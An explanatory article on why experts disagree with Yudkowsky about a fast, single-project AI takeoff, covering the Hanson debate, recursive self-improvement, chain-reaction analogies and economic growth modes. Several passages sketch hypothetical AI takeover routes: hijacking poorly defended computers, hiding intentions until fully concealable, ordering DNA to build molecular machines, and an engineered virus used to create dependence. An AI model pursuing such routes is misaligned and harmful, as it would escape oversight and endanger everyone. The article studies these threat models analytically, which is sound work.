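# Why experts disagree with Yudkowsky about a fast AI takeoff and a single dominant AI

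## What exactly do the two sides disagree about?

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. People who study it disagree about how long it would last, how many organisations would share in it and who would hold power afterwards. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued since the 2000s that an AI able to improve itself could go through takeoff inside one project in weeks or less, and end up far smarter than anything else on Earth. Participants in the debate call such a fast, single-project takeoff "foom". Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, is the best-known critic of the idea.

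The nickname "foom" covers several forecasts, which causes much of the confusion. They concern when AI will reach human level, how fast it will improve after that, whether the gains will stay in one project, and whether one power will end up in control of the world. People in the debate combine their answers to these questions in different ways. Hanson, for example, expects an enormous and abrupt rise in economic growth but thinks a lone winner is very unlikely.

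### The debate since 1965

The core idea, an "intelligence explosion", comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines, and the resulting explosion would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control, a proviso that Vernor Vinge's essay *Technological Singularity* preserves. Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but it was about when the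 machine would arrive, so its failure doesn't weaken the argument about what would happen next. In the famous passage, Good didn't say how long the explosion would take or whether it would stay in one laboratory.

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about those two gaps. In November and December 2008 they wrote dozens of posts replying to each other on Overcoming Bias, a blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of their live 2011 debate at Jane Street, a trading firm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a far larger audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which Compact's *AI and the Crisis of ‘Classical Liberalism’* (2026) credits with a profound effect on the AI industry. In late 2021 Yudkowsky had a second long argument, with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in blog posts and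 over a few hours in a chat channel. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) is the standard summary.

For most of this time AI could do hardly any AI research, so both sides had to argue from theory and historical analogy. That has changed. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improving AI as having moved from philosophical speculation to an active research priority. In February, the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) forecast that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American lab would grow from thousands to tens and then hundreds of thousands, nearly all of it AI. By September there was also data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites reports from Anthropic,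 which makes the Claude models. AI's share of the code Anthropic approved rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. The share of its research and development that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. The question was once debated on a blog, but this paper's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern machine learning, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

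### Arrival and speed

Hanson and Yudkowsky largely agreed about the arrival of machine intelligence. Early in the 2008 exchange, Hanson wrote that he thought both of them accepted that it would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, that it would more likely than not appear within a century, and that some people should already be thinking about how to make it friendly. They differed modestly about the route. Hanson expected emulations (working computer copies of particular human brains) to come first, in about two to six decades, while Yudkowsky thought programmers would more likely build an AI directly. Alexander points out that machine learning has since advanced much faster than brain emulation. That counts against Hanson's route, but it doesn't show whether he was wrong about a single dominant AI.

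Other critics reject the premise that superintelligence is plausible. When the debate came out as a free e-book, the economist Bryan Caplan wrote on Econlib that he was surprised Hanson accepted it. Caplan added that if superintelligence did come, it would come gradually and in a decentralised way, as Hanson said. Both economists reject foom, but they expect very different futures, and grouping them as "sceptics" hides their larger disagreement about whether superintelligence is plausible.

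On speed, Hanson is a gradualist, but he expects much faster change than Alexander's history suggests. It describes him as expecting a slow transition over decades, like the Industrial Revolution. Hanson sees a long record of steady growth in which a few rare events raised the growth rate: the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. He thinks another such event may already be overdue. The change would take a few years at most, and the economy would then double every week to month, compared with about every 25 years now. An economy that doubled every month would be about four thousand times larger after a year. Hanson held this view loosely, and saw a chance of between a quarter and a half that the old pattern would not roughly continue.

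Yudkowsky is less committed to extreme speed than his reputation suggests. In 2008 he defined "fast" as "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", but by the end of the exchange he had written that his core argument did not require a takeoff within a week and would still hold if it took two years. A takeoff is usually called fast if it takes days to months and slow if it takes years or longer, so his argument could hold even in a slow takeoff, provided one project stayed ahead throughout.

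Part of the apparent gap also arises because the two sides measure from different starting points. Hanson described the claim as one AI growing within about a week from unimportant to strong enough to take over the world, which he guessed would mean more than twenty successive tenfold increases in capability. Yudkowsky replied that this didn't sound right. He imagined the AI taking some number of years to reach a critical point, then going through two to six tenfold increases to reach molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things atom by atom), then growing further from there. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson paraphrases the view he opposes even more starkly, with a cheap and unnoticed machine in a basement becoming able to take over the world in, for example, a weekend. An estimate such as "a week" means little unless it specifies the starting and ending levels of capability.

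Christiano, whom Alexander calls the heir to Hanson's gradualism, stated his disagreement as a prediction that could be checked against economic statistics. He expects world output to double over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling would be slow compared with foom, but about six times faster than today's. He leans toward a gradual takeoff but still gives a fast one roughly a one in three chance.

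Some writers define recursive self-improvement more strictly than others. In the broad sense now common, it means AI doing the research that produces better AI, which then does that research better. In 2008, Yudkowsky used the term more narrowly, to mean an AI rewriting the algorithms it thinks with, and he complained about people who stretched it to cover humanity's invention of farming. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon die out. By that definition, AI companies are already engaged in recursive self-improvement, which is compatible with every position in the debate.

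"Intelligence explosion" has a similar problem. Chan and colleagues mean an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Ord uses explosive growth in a mathematical sense, to mean growth faster than any exponential. In the most extreme version, the curve would reach infinity at a definite date, though Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally, since some limit would intervene first. Someone could consistently accept one claim and deny the other. If AI progress sped up tenfold and then held at the new pace, a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks. That would be an explosion for Chan and colleagues but not by Ord's standard, because growth would still be a steady exponential, only at a higher rate.

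### One project or many

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about whether a takeoff would be local, meaning that a single team or system pulls far ahead while the rest of the world does not keep up. Yudkowsky himself remarked that most people who objected to his scenario objected to "fast", but that Hanson had objected to "local".

In November 2008, Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly and without warning go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at less than 1%, and judged that Yudkowsky put it at more than 10%. The second figure is Hanson's reading of Yudkowsky and only a lower bound. About two weeks later, Yudkowsky wrote that a fast, local jump was likely at some point in AI's development. Hanson's proposition also combines a single dominant AI with suddenness, surprise and a particular way of building AI, so the gap between the figures doesn't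 measure only their disagreement about whether a single AI would come to dominate.

*Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces the fullest short description of a local takeoff, from Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*. In this scenario, one AI and a small supporting team start with resources that are tiny on a global scale. They find a big innovation in the overall design of the AI's software, which lets them quickly find several related ones. The AI then becomes better than the rest of the world at some mix of stealing resources and making itself smarter. It uses that advantage to outgrow the world economy and take over, all within days to months. Hanson thinks this resembles the plot of a super-villain comic book.

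Though mocking, the description is useful because it shows how much has to go right for the leader and wrong for everyone else. The rest of the world also has AIs, and is also innovating and guarding against theft. Hanson thinks useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and that they spread to other firms, so in a very fast economy many firms grow very fast together. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that redesigns its own mind has a source of growth that its competitors lack.

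Locality and speed are different claims, but they aren't independent. Ord notes that recursive self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading AI and a rival a few months behind, which makes a winner-take-all outcome more likely. For example, if progress runs at ten times today's pace, a rival three months behind the leader is thirty months behind by today's standards. Expecting a faster takeoff is therefore some reason to take a local one more seriously. How strong a reason depends on whether the rival can copy the leader's advances faster than the leader makes new ones, which the growth rate alone doesn't determine.

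### Who ends up in control

The word for the endpoint, "singleton", comes from Bostrom (2005). *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, but so would a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic, and even a moral code could if it spread everywhere and enforced itself.

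Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. One of his reasons is that, over history, people have organised themselves at ever higher levels, from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. That reason doesn't depend on AI, so someone could expect a singleton in the distant future and reject foom completely. A local takeoff is one way a singleton could form. It would give one project what Bostrom's 2014 book calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination.

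In 2008, when Hanson seemed to equate having that advantage with using it to rule people, Yudkowsky objected that a mind could be more powerful than any other and still leave people alone. The superintelligence he hoped for would set up better rules for the world and then fade into the background. By Bostrom's definition, it could still be a singleton for as long as it existed and nobody could successfully challenge it. When critics accuse Yudkowsky of wanting a machine dictator and he denies it, both sides may be describing the same arrangement.

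Dean Ball, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration and a self-described classical liberal, takes AI very seriously. He co-wrote an article calling for guardrails against catastrophic risk, and has wondered whether AI might one day perform enough of the state's core functions to make new forms of civilisation possible. According to the Compact essay, however, he does not consider a singleton in Bostrom's sense likely. He prefers to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which remade the world without anyone having planned the result.

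Concerns about who might take control have also changed since 2008. Few people now worry about an unnoticed machine in a basement, because the leading systems belong to large companies that governments watch closely. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, or that people with privileged access to the best AI could overpower the institutions meant to check them. Neither danger requires an AI to escape or a small team to outgrow the rest of the world. A lead of a few months might suffice if progress were fast enough and rivals could not copy it in time.

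## What is Yudkowsky's argument for a fast takeoff by a single AI?

Yudkowsky's argument begins with a difference between AI and earlier technology. For thousands of years people have used tools to make better tools, but the brains that design the tools have stayed much the same. An AI that could do AI research would be able to improve the thing that does the designing. Yudkowsky worked out the consequences in his 2008 posts and a technical report in 2013. Put in order, the argument has seven steps:

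1. Small changes in the design of a mind can make it far more powerful. (Argued, from human evolution.)
2. An AI that can do AI research can use its discoveries to improve its own reasoning, which makes the next discoveries easier. (Argued, from the nature of software.)
3. Each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar value, so the process sustains itself. (Argued, from evolution and the history of technology, but without any measurement of AI.)
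4. Each round of improvement takes little time, because it needs only new software and computers that already exist. (Partly argued, partly assumed.)
5. Other projects can't easily copy or buy the improvements. (Argued, from the state of AI research in 2008.)
6. A lead of days or weeks therefore grows into a huge lead in ability. (Follows if the earlier steps hold.)
7. The leading AI uses that ability to take control before anyone can stop it. (Mostly assumed.)

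Someone who accepts the first four steps has reason to expect a fast takeoff. A single winner requires the other three as well.

### The evidence from evolution

In the post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), Yudkowsky suggested that general intelligence may have a threshold, so that a few last changes could make a mind just short of it far more powerful. For example, only humans build nuclear reactors, though the biological differences between humans and chimpanzees are modest. The two species share about 95% of their DNA, and their lines separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about three times as large as expected for a primate of our size, and the prefrontal cortex about six times.

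Yudkowsky (2013) also argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that if better brains had become steeply harder to find, the later stages of human evolution should have taken much longer than the earlier ones. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* didn't take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Even natural selection, which works blindly through small variations on what already exists, seems not to have met sharply diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence, so a designer who understood how minds work should do better.

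This is decent evidence that small changes can produce large gains, but much weaker evidence that another such gain lies just above the human level, because evolution has produced a technological species only once. Yudkowsky acknowledged this in 2008, when he wrote that the comparison with chimpanzees only "lightly suggests" a threshold, since a few million years is also long enough for many separate changes to add up. In 2013 he called his own summary of the timing incredibly oversimplified. Hanson replied, in a comment he and Yudkowsky reprinted, that a fourfold difference in brain size was far from enough to rule out diminishing returns.

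Yudkowsky had become more confident by 2021. He told Christiano that natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, so the jump from ape to human shows that a small addition to a narrow mind can open up many new domains at once.

### Why a self-improving AI differs from a firm with good tools

Natural selection improved brains, but the better brains didn't improve natural selection. Yudkowsky distinguished several ways progress can jump to explain what changes when better brains do improve the process that produces them. He described three in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008).

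A cascade is a chain of different developments, each of which makes the next more likely. For example, farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debt, and then to writing. A cycle is one step that people repeat, using its output as the next input, as when an investor uses the interest from bonds to buy more bonds. An insight is knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve, and Yudkowsky's example is calculus.

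Human history is full of all three, but it contains very little of what Yudkowsky called recursion, where the product of a mind's work changes the mind itself. Recursion is the subject of *Recursion, Magic* (2008). In his example, someone gives an AI the ordinary programming task of writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI happens to use the old algorithm for its own memory, so it installs the new one. It then has a better memory for its next task, which might be to improve the way it plans.

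Hanson had asked why the same reasoning wouldn't apply to a clever company. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the engineer whose team built the computer mouse and a working hypertext system in the 1960s. The team aimed to use better tools to build better tools, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and never came close to dominating anything. Yudkowsky replied that a mouse might make its user 10% better at some kinds of problem, but it doesn't design the next mouse. The user still has to do the hard thinking, with a brain the mouse hasn't changed. If every click had raised Engelbart's IQ by a point, he wrote, there might have been "a situation on our hands". Engelbart's team also bought its chips and electricity from other companies, so it couldn't speed up progress in either.

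The distinction is real, but today's AI companies fall between the two cases. A language model doesn't edit its own reasoning while it runs. Staff and AI agents together design a successor, then train it for weeks or months on chips that other firms make. In that respect an AI company resembles Engelbart's team, although AI does a growing share of the intellectual work. One commenter on *Hard Takeoff* anticipated part of this. He expected the code of a real AI to be small and already well optimised, with most of the mind consisting of learned connection strengths that even the AI would struggle to understand. He added that such an AI might still build a better successor. His objection therefore weakens the idea of a program rewriting itself line by line more than the idea of feedback.

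Recursion doesn't guarantee an explosion either, and Yudkowsky gave two examples of it failing. In the first, someone takes a compiler, a program that translates programmers' code into machine instructions, and runs it on its own code. Suppose the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, and the extra speed lets it find a few more savings on the next pass. Its total gain rises to 24%, then 24.8%, but never passes 25%, because each new gain is only a fifth of the one before. The second example is EURISKO, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980. EURISKO could revise its own rules of thumb, including the rules for revising rules, and it became champion at a war game called Traveller, but then its progress stalled. Yudkowsky thought this was because EURISKO lacked insight and so was searching for improvements almost blindly.

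### The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction

Yudkowsky therefore needed to explain why some self-improving systems stall and others might not. His 2013 report treats this as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much thinking ability an AI gains when it uses the ability it already has to improve itself.

Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first artificial chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in a pile of uranium and graphite at the University of Chicago in December 1942. A uranium atom that splits releases neutrons, and some of them split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new splits that each split causes. A burst of splitting dies away when k is below 1 and grows when k is above 1. Fermi calculated that k would pass 1 between the pile's 56th and 57th layers of bricks. With k at 1.0006, the number of neutrons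 doubled every two minutes, growing about 16,000 times before Fermi shut the pile down after 28 minutes. With k at 0.9994, the number would have levelled off. Someone who reasoned only from the first 56 layers would have expected the next one to make little difference.

The same arithmetic applies to software. Suppose an AI finds 100 improvements to itself, and each one makes k more improvements of equal value possible in the next round.

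| Improvements found in | k = 0.9 | k = 1.0 | k = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the starting round | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| round 10 | 35 | 100 | 259 |
| round 20 | 12 | 100 | 673 |
| round 50 | fewer than 1 | 100 | 11,739 |
| all rounds up to 50 | 995 | 5,100 | about 128,000 |

If k is 0.9, the total never passes 1,000, but if k is 1.1, it grows without limit until improvements start to run out and k falls.

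The table doesn't show how long a round takes, which matters as much as k. At a k of 1.1, the yield doubles about every seven rounds. That is about seven months if each round requires training a new model and takes a month, or seven hours if a round takes an hour. Fermi's pile was above the threshold only because of the roughly 0.6% of its neutrons that emerged after a delay, so it grew slowly enough to control. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached a k of 1.0006, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky likewise calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can reinvest its gains quickly, for example without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.

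He described three possible outcomes. In the first, returns shrink so fast that a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann achieve little more than one copy, and companies find it cheaper to keep employing people. In the second, k stays slightly above 1 and AIs gradually speed up the whole world economy, which is roughly the view he attributes to Hanson. In the third, k for quick improvements is well above 1, and the first system to exceed 1 gets far ahead of everyone else.

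The central argument of *Hard Takeoff* is that the middle outcome, in which AI advances at a pace people could comfortably follow, is unlikely. If an investor spends the interest on a bond, total receipts grow linearly (y = mt), but if the investor reinvests it, income is proportional to what has already built up (dy/dt = my) and the total grows exponentially. Human technology already grows roughly exponentially, even though researchers' brains don't improve. Yudkowsky argued that if the gains also improved the researchers, the curve ought to change character, and either the improvements would soon stop producing more improvements or the process would run away. The middle outcome would require diminishing returns to cancel out the feedback almost exactly, which he compared to passing through a narrow keyhole.

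A commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky had also said no mathematics could predict the course of a takeoff, and asked how he could then know that the keyhole was narrow. Yudkowsky answered that predicting exactly where an asteroid will go is a different problem from estimating the size of the region it must pass through to hit the Earth. This answer works only if the region is small, and the table gives some reason to doubt that. A k of 1.1 with monthly rounds leads to a doubling time of about seven months, as does a k of 1.5 with four-month rounds. Yudkowsky could reply that neither number would stay fixed, because a smarter AI would raise k and shorten the rounds. Whether it could shorten them much depends on how far progress relies on slow physical work such as training runs, experiments and chip production, which can't be determined from the 2008 posts or the chain-reaction comparison.

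Yudkowsky said he did not intend the chain reaction as an argument by analogy, and he noted that Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate k in advance, while nobody has a comparable theory of minds. *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* adds that a uranium pile repeats the same reaction, but an AI can't make the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so it has to find something new each time. This makes smooth growth less likely and diminishing returns possible. On the other hand, an AI, unlike uranium, might well try to get round whatever was holding it back. The chain reaction shows how a tiny change can separate a fizzle from an explosion, but it provides no evidence about which side of that line AI is on. Researchers began trying to measure that only much later.

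### Why the rounds might be short

*Hard Takeoff* gives two main reasons to expect quick rounds of self-improvement. One is that an AI can acquire hardware far faster than evolution can grow brains. Yudkowsky imagines an AI on a thousand processors whose current list of changes to itself will take fifty years, so by human standards it has stalled. It then takes over poorly defended computers across the internet, or legally rents a great deal of computing power. Even if 10,000 times the hardware makes it improve only ten times as fast, the fifty years shrink to five, and every later improvement runs on the larger system too. Adding hardware could push self-improvement from just below the threshold to above it, as adding bricks did for Fermi's pile.

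The other reason is the speed of computers. A neuron fires perhaps 100 times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran about two billion cycles a second. Researchers didn't yet know how to turn this speed into good thinking, so Yudkowsky thought whoever found out how might suddenly put a large amount of unused capacity to use. He expected the biggest jump when an AI became able to do AI theory, meaning it could rewrite a standard AI textbook in addition to its own code.

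Both reasons depend on plenty of suitable computing power being idle when the decisive AI arrives. That was plausible in 2008, when most AI research ran on modest machines. The leading models now need data centres full of specialised chips, and their owners already use as much capacity as they can get. An escaped AI could still gain from stealing or renting more computing power, but hijacked home computers would help it less than Yudkowsky pictured.

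### From speed to a single winner

A fast takeoff could still advance many AIs together. Yudkowsky expected one to pull ahead mainly because AI systems have trouble sharing what they learn. In a December 2008 post that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, he observed that AI programs of the time had so little in common that their developers almost never reused what another program had learned. Two AIs that see the same apple will each represent it in what is effectively a private language. An AI can install an improvement in itself much more easily than it can sell the improvement to a system with a different design. So the gains compound within the AI that makes them, and human brains get none because nobody can upgrade them.

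This is the most dated part of the argument. Most leading models now share one basic design, the transformer, so a trick that improves one will often improve another. *New report*, the post that introduced his 2013 paper, lists the question of whether to expect a fast takeoff by one project or by the whole economy, and calls the minimum conditions for starting one a "great open uncertainty". *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* points out that the argument also assumes self-improvement is the fastest route to better AI. If a project drawing on the whole world's research could advance faster, an AI improving itself alone would gain no lead.

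When a project can keep its gains to itself, a small lead in time can matter a great deal. Yudkowsky illustrated this with the brain emulations that Hanson expects. Suppose several states have emulated researchers who think 10,000 times as fast as people, and one state finds a way to make its own run 50% faster, fifty minutes before its rivals do. Fifty minutes is nearly a year to the researchers, and the speed-up lets them do about half a year of extra work in that time, during which they may find the next speed-up. In today's economy, a laboratory with a battery that is 50% better still has to build a factory, and competitors have years to catch up.

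Yudkowsky said he didn't believe in this particular future. His point was that races become less stable as projects depend less on outside suppliers. He accepted that regular sharing might keep competitors level, and thought this could well happen with nanotechnology. But he argued that AI progress contains cliffs, so even after years of sharing, one project might make a discovery that gave it the option of taking over the world. The cliffs depend on his earlier claim that progress jumps once an AI can do AI theory, and he gave no separate argument for them.

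The AI must then turn intelligence into physical power. In the 2013 version, it first works out how to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours, and uses the resulting proteins to build molecular machines, which build faster computers and whatever else it needs. Yudkowsky assumes that such machines are possible and that a sufficiently intelligent designer could get them working with little trial and error. He had been more cautious in 2008, when he criticised Eric Drexler, the leading theorist of nanotechnology, for assuming that faulty parts would always fail in obvious ways. He gave the difficulty of debugging as his main reason for thinking nanotechnology might arrive gradually. In reality, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without a takeoff happening first.

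Finally, the AI has to want control. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that would get 10 units of whatever it values by sharing its technology and trading, or 1,000 by taking over. He made up the numbers to illustrate that an AI whose goals leave out human welfare gains little by bargaining with people it can overpower. Whether an AI would have such goals is a separate question about how hard it is to give an AI the values its makers intend. Showing that takeoff would be fast doesn't establish that it would have them.

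### Ordinary growth until the end

In his 2021 argument with Christiano, Yudkowsky said he mainly expected a takeoff to come without early signs in economic statistics, with the economy growing at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. He saw no need for growth to reach 30% or 3,000% first.

Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect a fast takeoff. Regulation and institutional habit slow the spread of new technology, so an AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little when approval takes months. An AI that can hide most of its intentions has reason to wait until it can hide all of them. Most importantly, he argued that a system with 95% of the final technology need not have anything close to 95% of the effect. He pointed out that a nearly critical nuclear pile existed only about an hour before Fermi's critical one, and that no earlier cryptocurrency had both most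 of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its success.

Yudkowsky's position is coherent and consistent with several more years of normal growth. Such growth wouldn't favor his view over gradualism, though, because gradualists who think powerful AI is still some way off also expect normal growth for now. The four-year doubling of world output that Christiano predicts would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky if AI caused it. In his 2008 post, Yudkowsky described another result that he thought shouldn't happen, in which programmers push an AI that mostly doesn't modify itself somewhat beyond the level of a very smart human, and it continues to improve smoothly without an intelligence explosion.

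### What the 2025 book kept and dropped

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, no longer make foom a premise. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods like today's, it will pursue goals its makers didn't choose and kill everyone in the process. It would do this because it has other uses for the material people depend on, even if it doesn't hate them. The book leaves open whether an intelligence explosion will happen, and in its illustrative story the AI gains control without one. This AI works patiently, keeps backup plans and uses an engineered virus to make people dependent on it.

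The kind of AI Yudkowsky describes has also changed. In 2008 it was largely a program that understood and rewrote its own code, but in the book it is produced by training, and its makers understand little of what goes on inside it.

The book's argument doesn't require a single AI either, which makes it closer to the 2008 posts than it looks. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that several AIs might advance in step, trade improvements, reach a compromise among themselves and still leave humanity with nothing. He expected one AI to win, but he never thought that having many would make people safe. Showing that gains will spread between companies therefore weakens the case for foom without refuting the book. Nor does accepting the book's argument give someone a reason to expect foom.

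Speed still affects how much warning people get. In a takeoff that lasts years, researchers can study failures in weaker systems before stronger ones arrive. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such warnings may come, but they doubt that fixes that work on an AI too weak to take over would keep working on one strong enough to do so. If the fixes failed on the stronger AI, people would have no chance to correct them.

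## Why does Robin Hanson expect the gains to spread?

A single AI can win only if the project that owns it improves faster than the rest of the world combined and rivals can't copy it. Hanson thinks this combination is extremely rare in the history of technology. He opened his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, which they later published, by asking about a company instead of an AI.

### UberTool and Engelbart's team

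Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that is looking for investors. It has picked out a set of tools that are unusually good for improving one another, and it plans to spend millions of dollars on doing so. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep its main improvements to itself and continue until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. The potential profit is so large that even a tiny chance of success would justify investing. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that UberTool had even that chance. He wrote that bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that no more than three in human history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

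Yudkowsky answered that UberTool would need an innovation on the scale of animal brains, human brains, farming or industry, and he thought farming was too low a standard. He added that he would distrust an UberTool that talked about return on investment, because people who truly believed in such a plan would not act that way.

Hanson's closest real example of a small group improving its own tools was Engelbart's team, which failed to take off. In 1962, Engelbart published a plan for using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968, he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, video conferencing, email and hypertext in one demonstration. He was working with what Hanson considered the most powerful invention of the century, he understood in detail what the tools would look like, and he had a skilled team for many years. If a small group could take off this way, Engelbart's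 should have had a good chance.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart had merely missed a few key ideas, and thought that even a look at modern software wouldn't have made much difference. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually build up among a large community of makers and users. Hanson's 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity* explains why. A tractor can have thousands of parts, and each part can rely on dozens of technologies, so even a spectacular improvement to one part usually improves the tractor only a little. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, so it should improve most smoothly of all. Hanson pointed out that no single technology had much effect on world growth between 1950 and 2003.

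Yudkowsky's main reply was that a computer mouse doesn't design the next mouse. He also asked Hanson how Engelbart differed from the two cases in which something had taken over the world, the first living things and the human brain. For billions of years before life began, a star that burned longer than others passed nothing on to the next star. The first molecule that could copy itself changed this, because some copying errors produced better copiers, and each of these became the starting point in the search for still better ones. All the copies together probably weighed far less than a mountain, but Yudkowsky thought the search mattered, not the amount of material.

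These examples show that one lineage can take over. But AI companies have competitors that can study and copy their designs, which the first replicator did not.

### What makes a winner's lead large or small

Hanson tried to make the disagreement more precise by asking what determines how far ahead the best firm finishes when several compete to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone. He listed fifteen factors, and the ones below matter most for AI.

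| Factor | Effect on the winner's lead | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative advantage | Larger | Winning one round gives a firm more resources for the next |
| Cheap seizure of resources | Larger | The first to arrive can grab something for much less than it is worth |
| Lumpy design | Larger | Quality depends on a few crucial choices, not many small ones |
| Legal barriers to sharing | Larger | Competitors can't exchange information or parts |
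| Information leaks | Smaller | Rivals copy the best firm |
| Shared standards | Smaller | Rivals can understand and use what leaks |
| Dependence on other firms | Smaller | The winner's suppliers gain too |
| More competitors | Mixed | The best firm beats the second best by less, but the average by more |

Yudkowsky agreed with the whole list and added several factors. One was how differently the competitors are designed. Another, which he called "recursivity", was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. He thought these two factors and cumulative advantage explained why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. He also pointed out that an AI that seized poorly defended computers could then defend them against other AIs, and that competitors with different values would share less, especially if they thought the race had a single enormous prize.

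Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood recursivity and didn't see why AIs would have more cumulative advantage than human teams with tools. He and Yudkowsky largely agreed about what would produce a single winner, but disagreed about how strongly each factor would apply to AI.

Hanson's case for small leads rests partly on a historical trend. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but the first farmers and the first industrialists gained much less over everyone else. In *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson, 2008), he suggested three reasons why pioneers have gained less each time:

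- **Information spreads more easily.** When living things couldn't share a useful innovation, it spread mainly because those who had it displaced those who didn't. People can copy a good idea from a neighbour.
- **Economies depend on each other more.** Britain started the Industrial Revolution but did not gain much on the rest of Western Europe, because the region developed together. Western Europe as a whole gained far more on outsiders.
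- **Fewer generations pass in each doubling of the economy.** If a pioneer's head start lasts for a fixed share of the doubling time, the pioneer's descendants have fewer generations in which to displace everyone else.

The point about generations is the least reliable for AI, and Hanson acknowledged that it was sensitive to changes in generation times. If a human generation is 25 years, the economy took roughly 9,000 generations to double among foragers, about 36 among farmers, and less than one in the industrial era. An AI that could copy itself in an hour would fit about 700 generations into a month, which would reverse the trend. But if a generation is the several months it takes to train a new model, the trend would continue.

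The point about sharing information is stronger, but it depends on rivals being able to see what the leader has done. A commenter on the post objected that farming and industrial methods are hard to hide, whereas a company can keep an AI's code on its own servers and let customers see only the output. This is a good objection, but it doesn't show that the company's methods would stay secret, because employees change jobs and researchers at different companies often have the same idea.

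### The growth-mode argument

Hanson's other historical argument concerns how fast the whole economy might grow. He takes an outside view, which means he forecasts from similar past cases instead of from a causal model of the case at hand. Psychologists have found that this often works better. In one study that Yudkowsky cites, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When the researchers asked the students when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline.

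For the economy, Hanson needed a very long record. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) uses estimates of world output over two million years, built mostly from estimates of population. Hanson modelled this history as a few "growth modes", long periods in which output doubles at a steady rate until a faster mode takes over. These are the results from the model he preferred:

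| Growth mode | When it became dominant | Doubling time | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 8.9 | about 150 times |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 7.6 | about 250 times |
| Industry | about 2020 | 6.3 years | more than 9.2 | about 145 times |

Hanson measures the speed-up for foraging against the growth of animal brains, whose maximum size doubled about every 34 million years. The date for industry is late because of how the model blends an old mode with a new one. If the old mode alone would produce output x and the new mode alone would produce y, total output is (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a). When a is 1, the two are added. A larger value makes the switch sharper, and a value near 0 makes it very gradual. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the move to farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but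 at only 0.094 for the move to industry, because industry and farming helped each other grow. By this account, the Industrial Revolution was only about half complete when he wrote.

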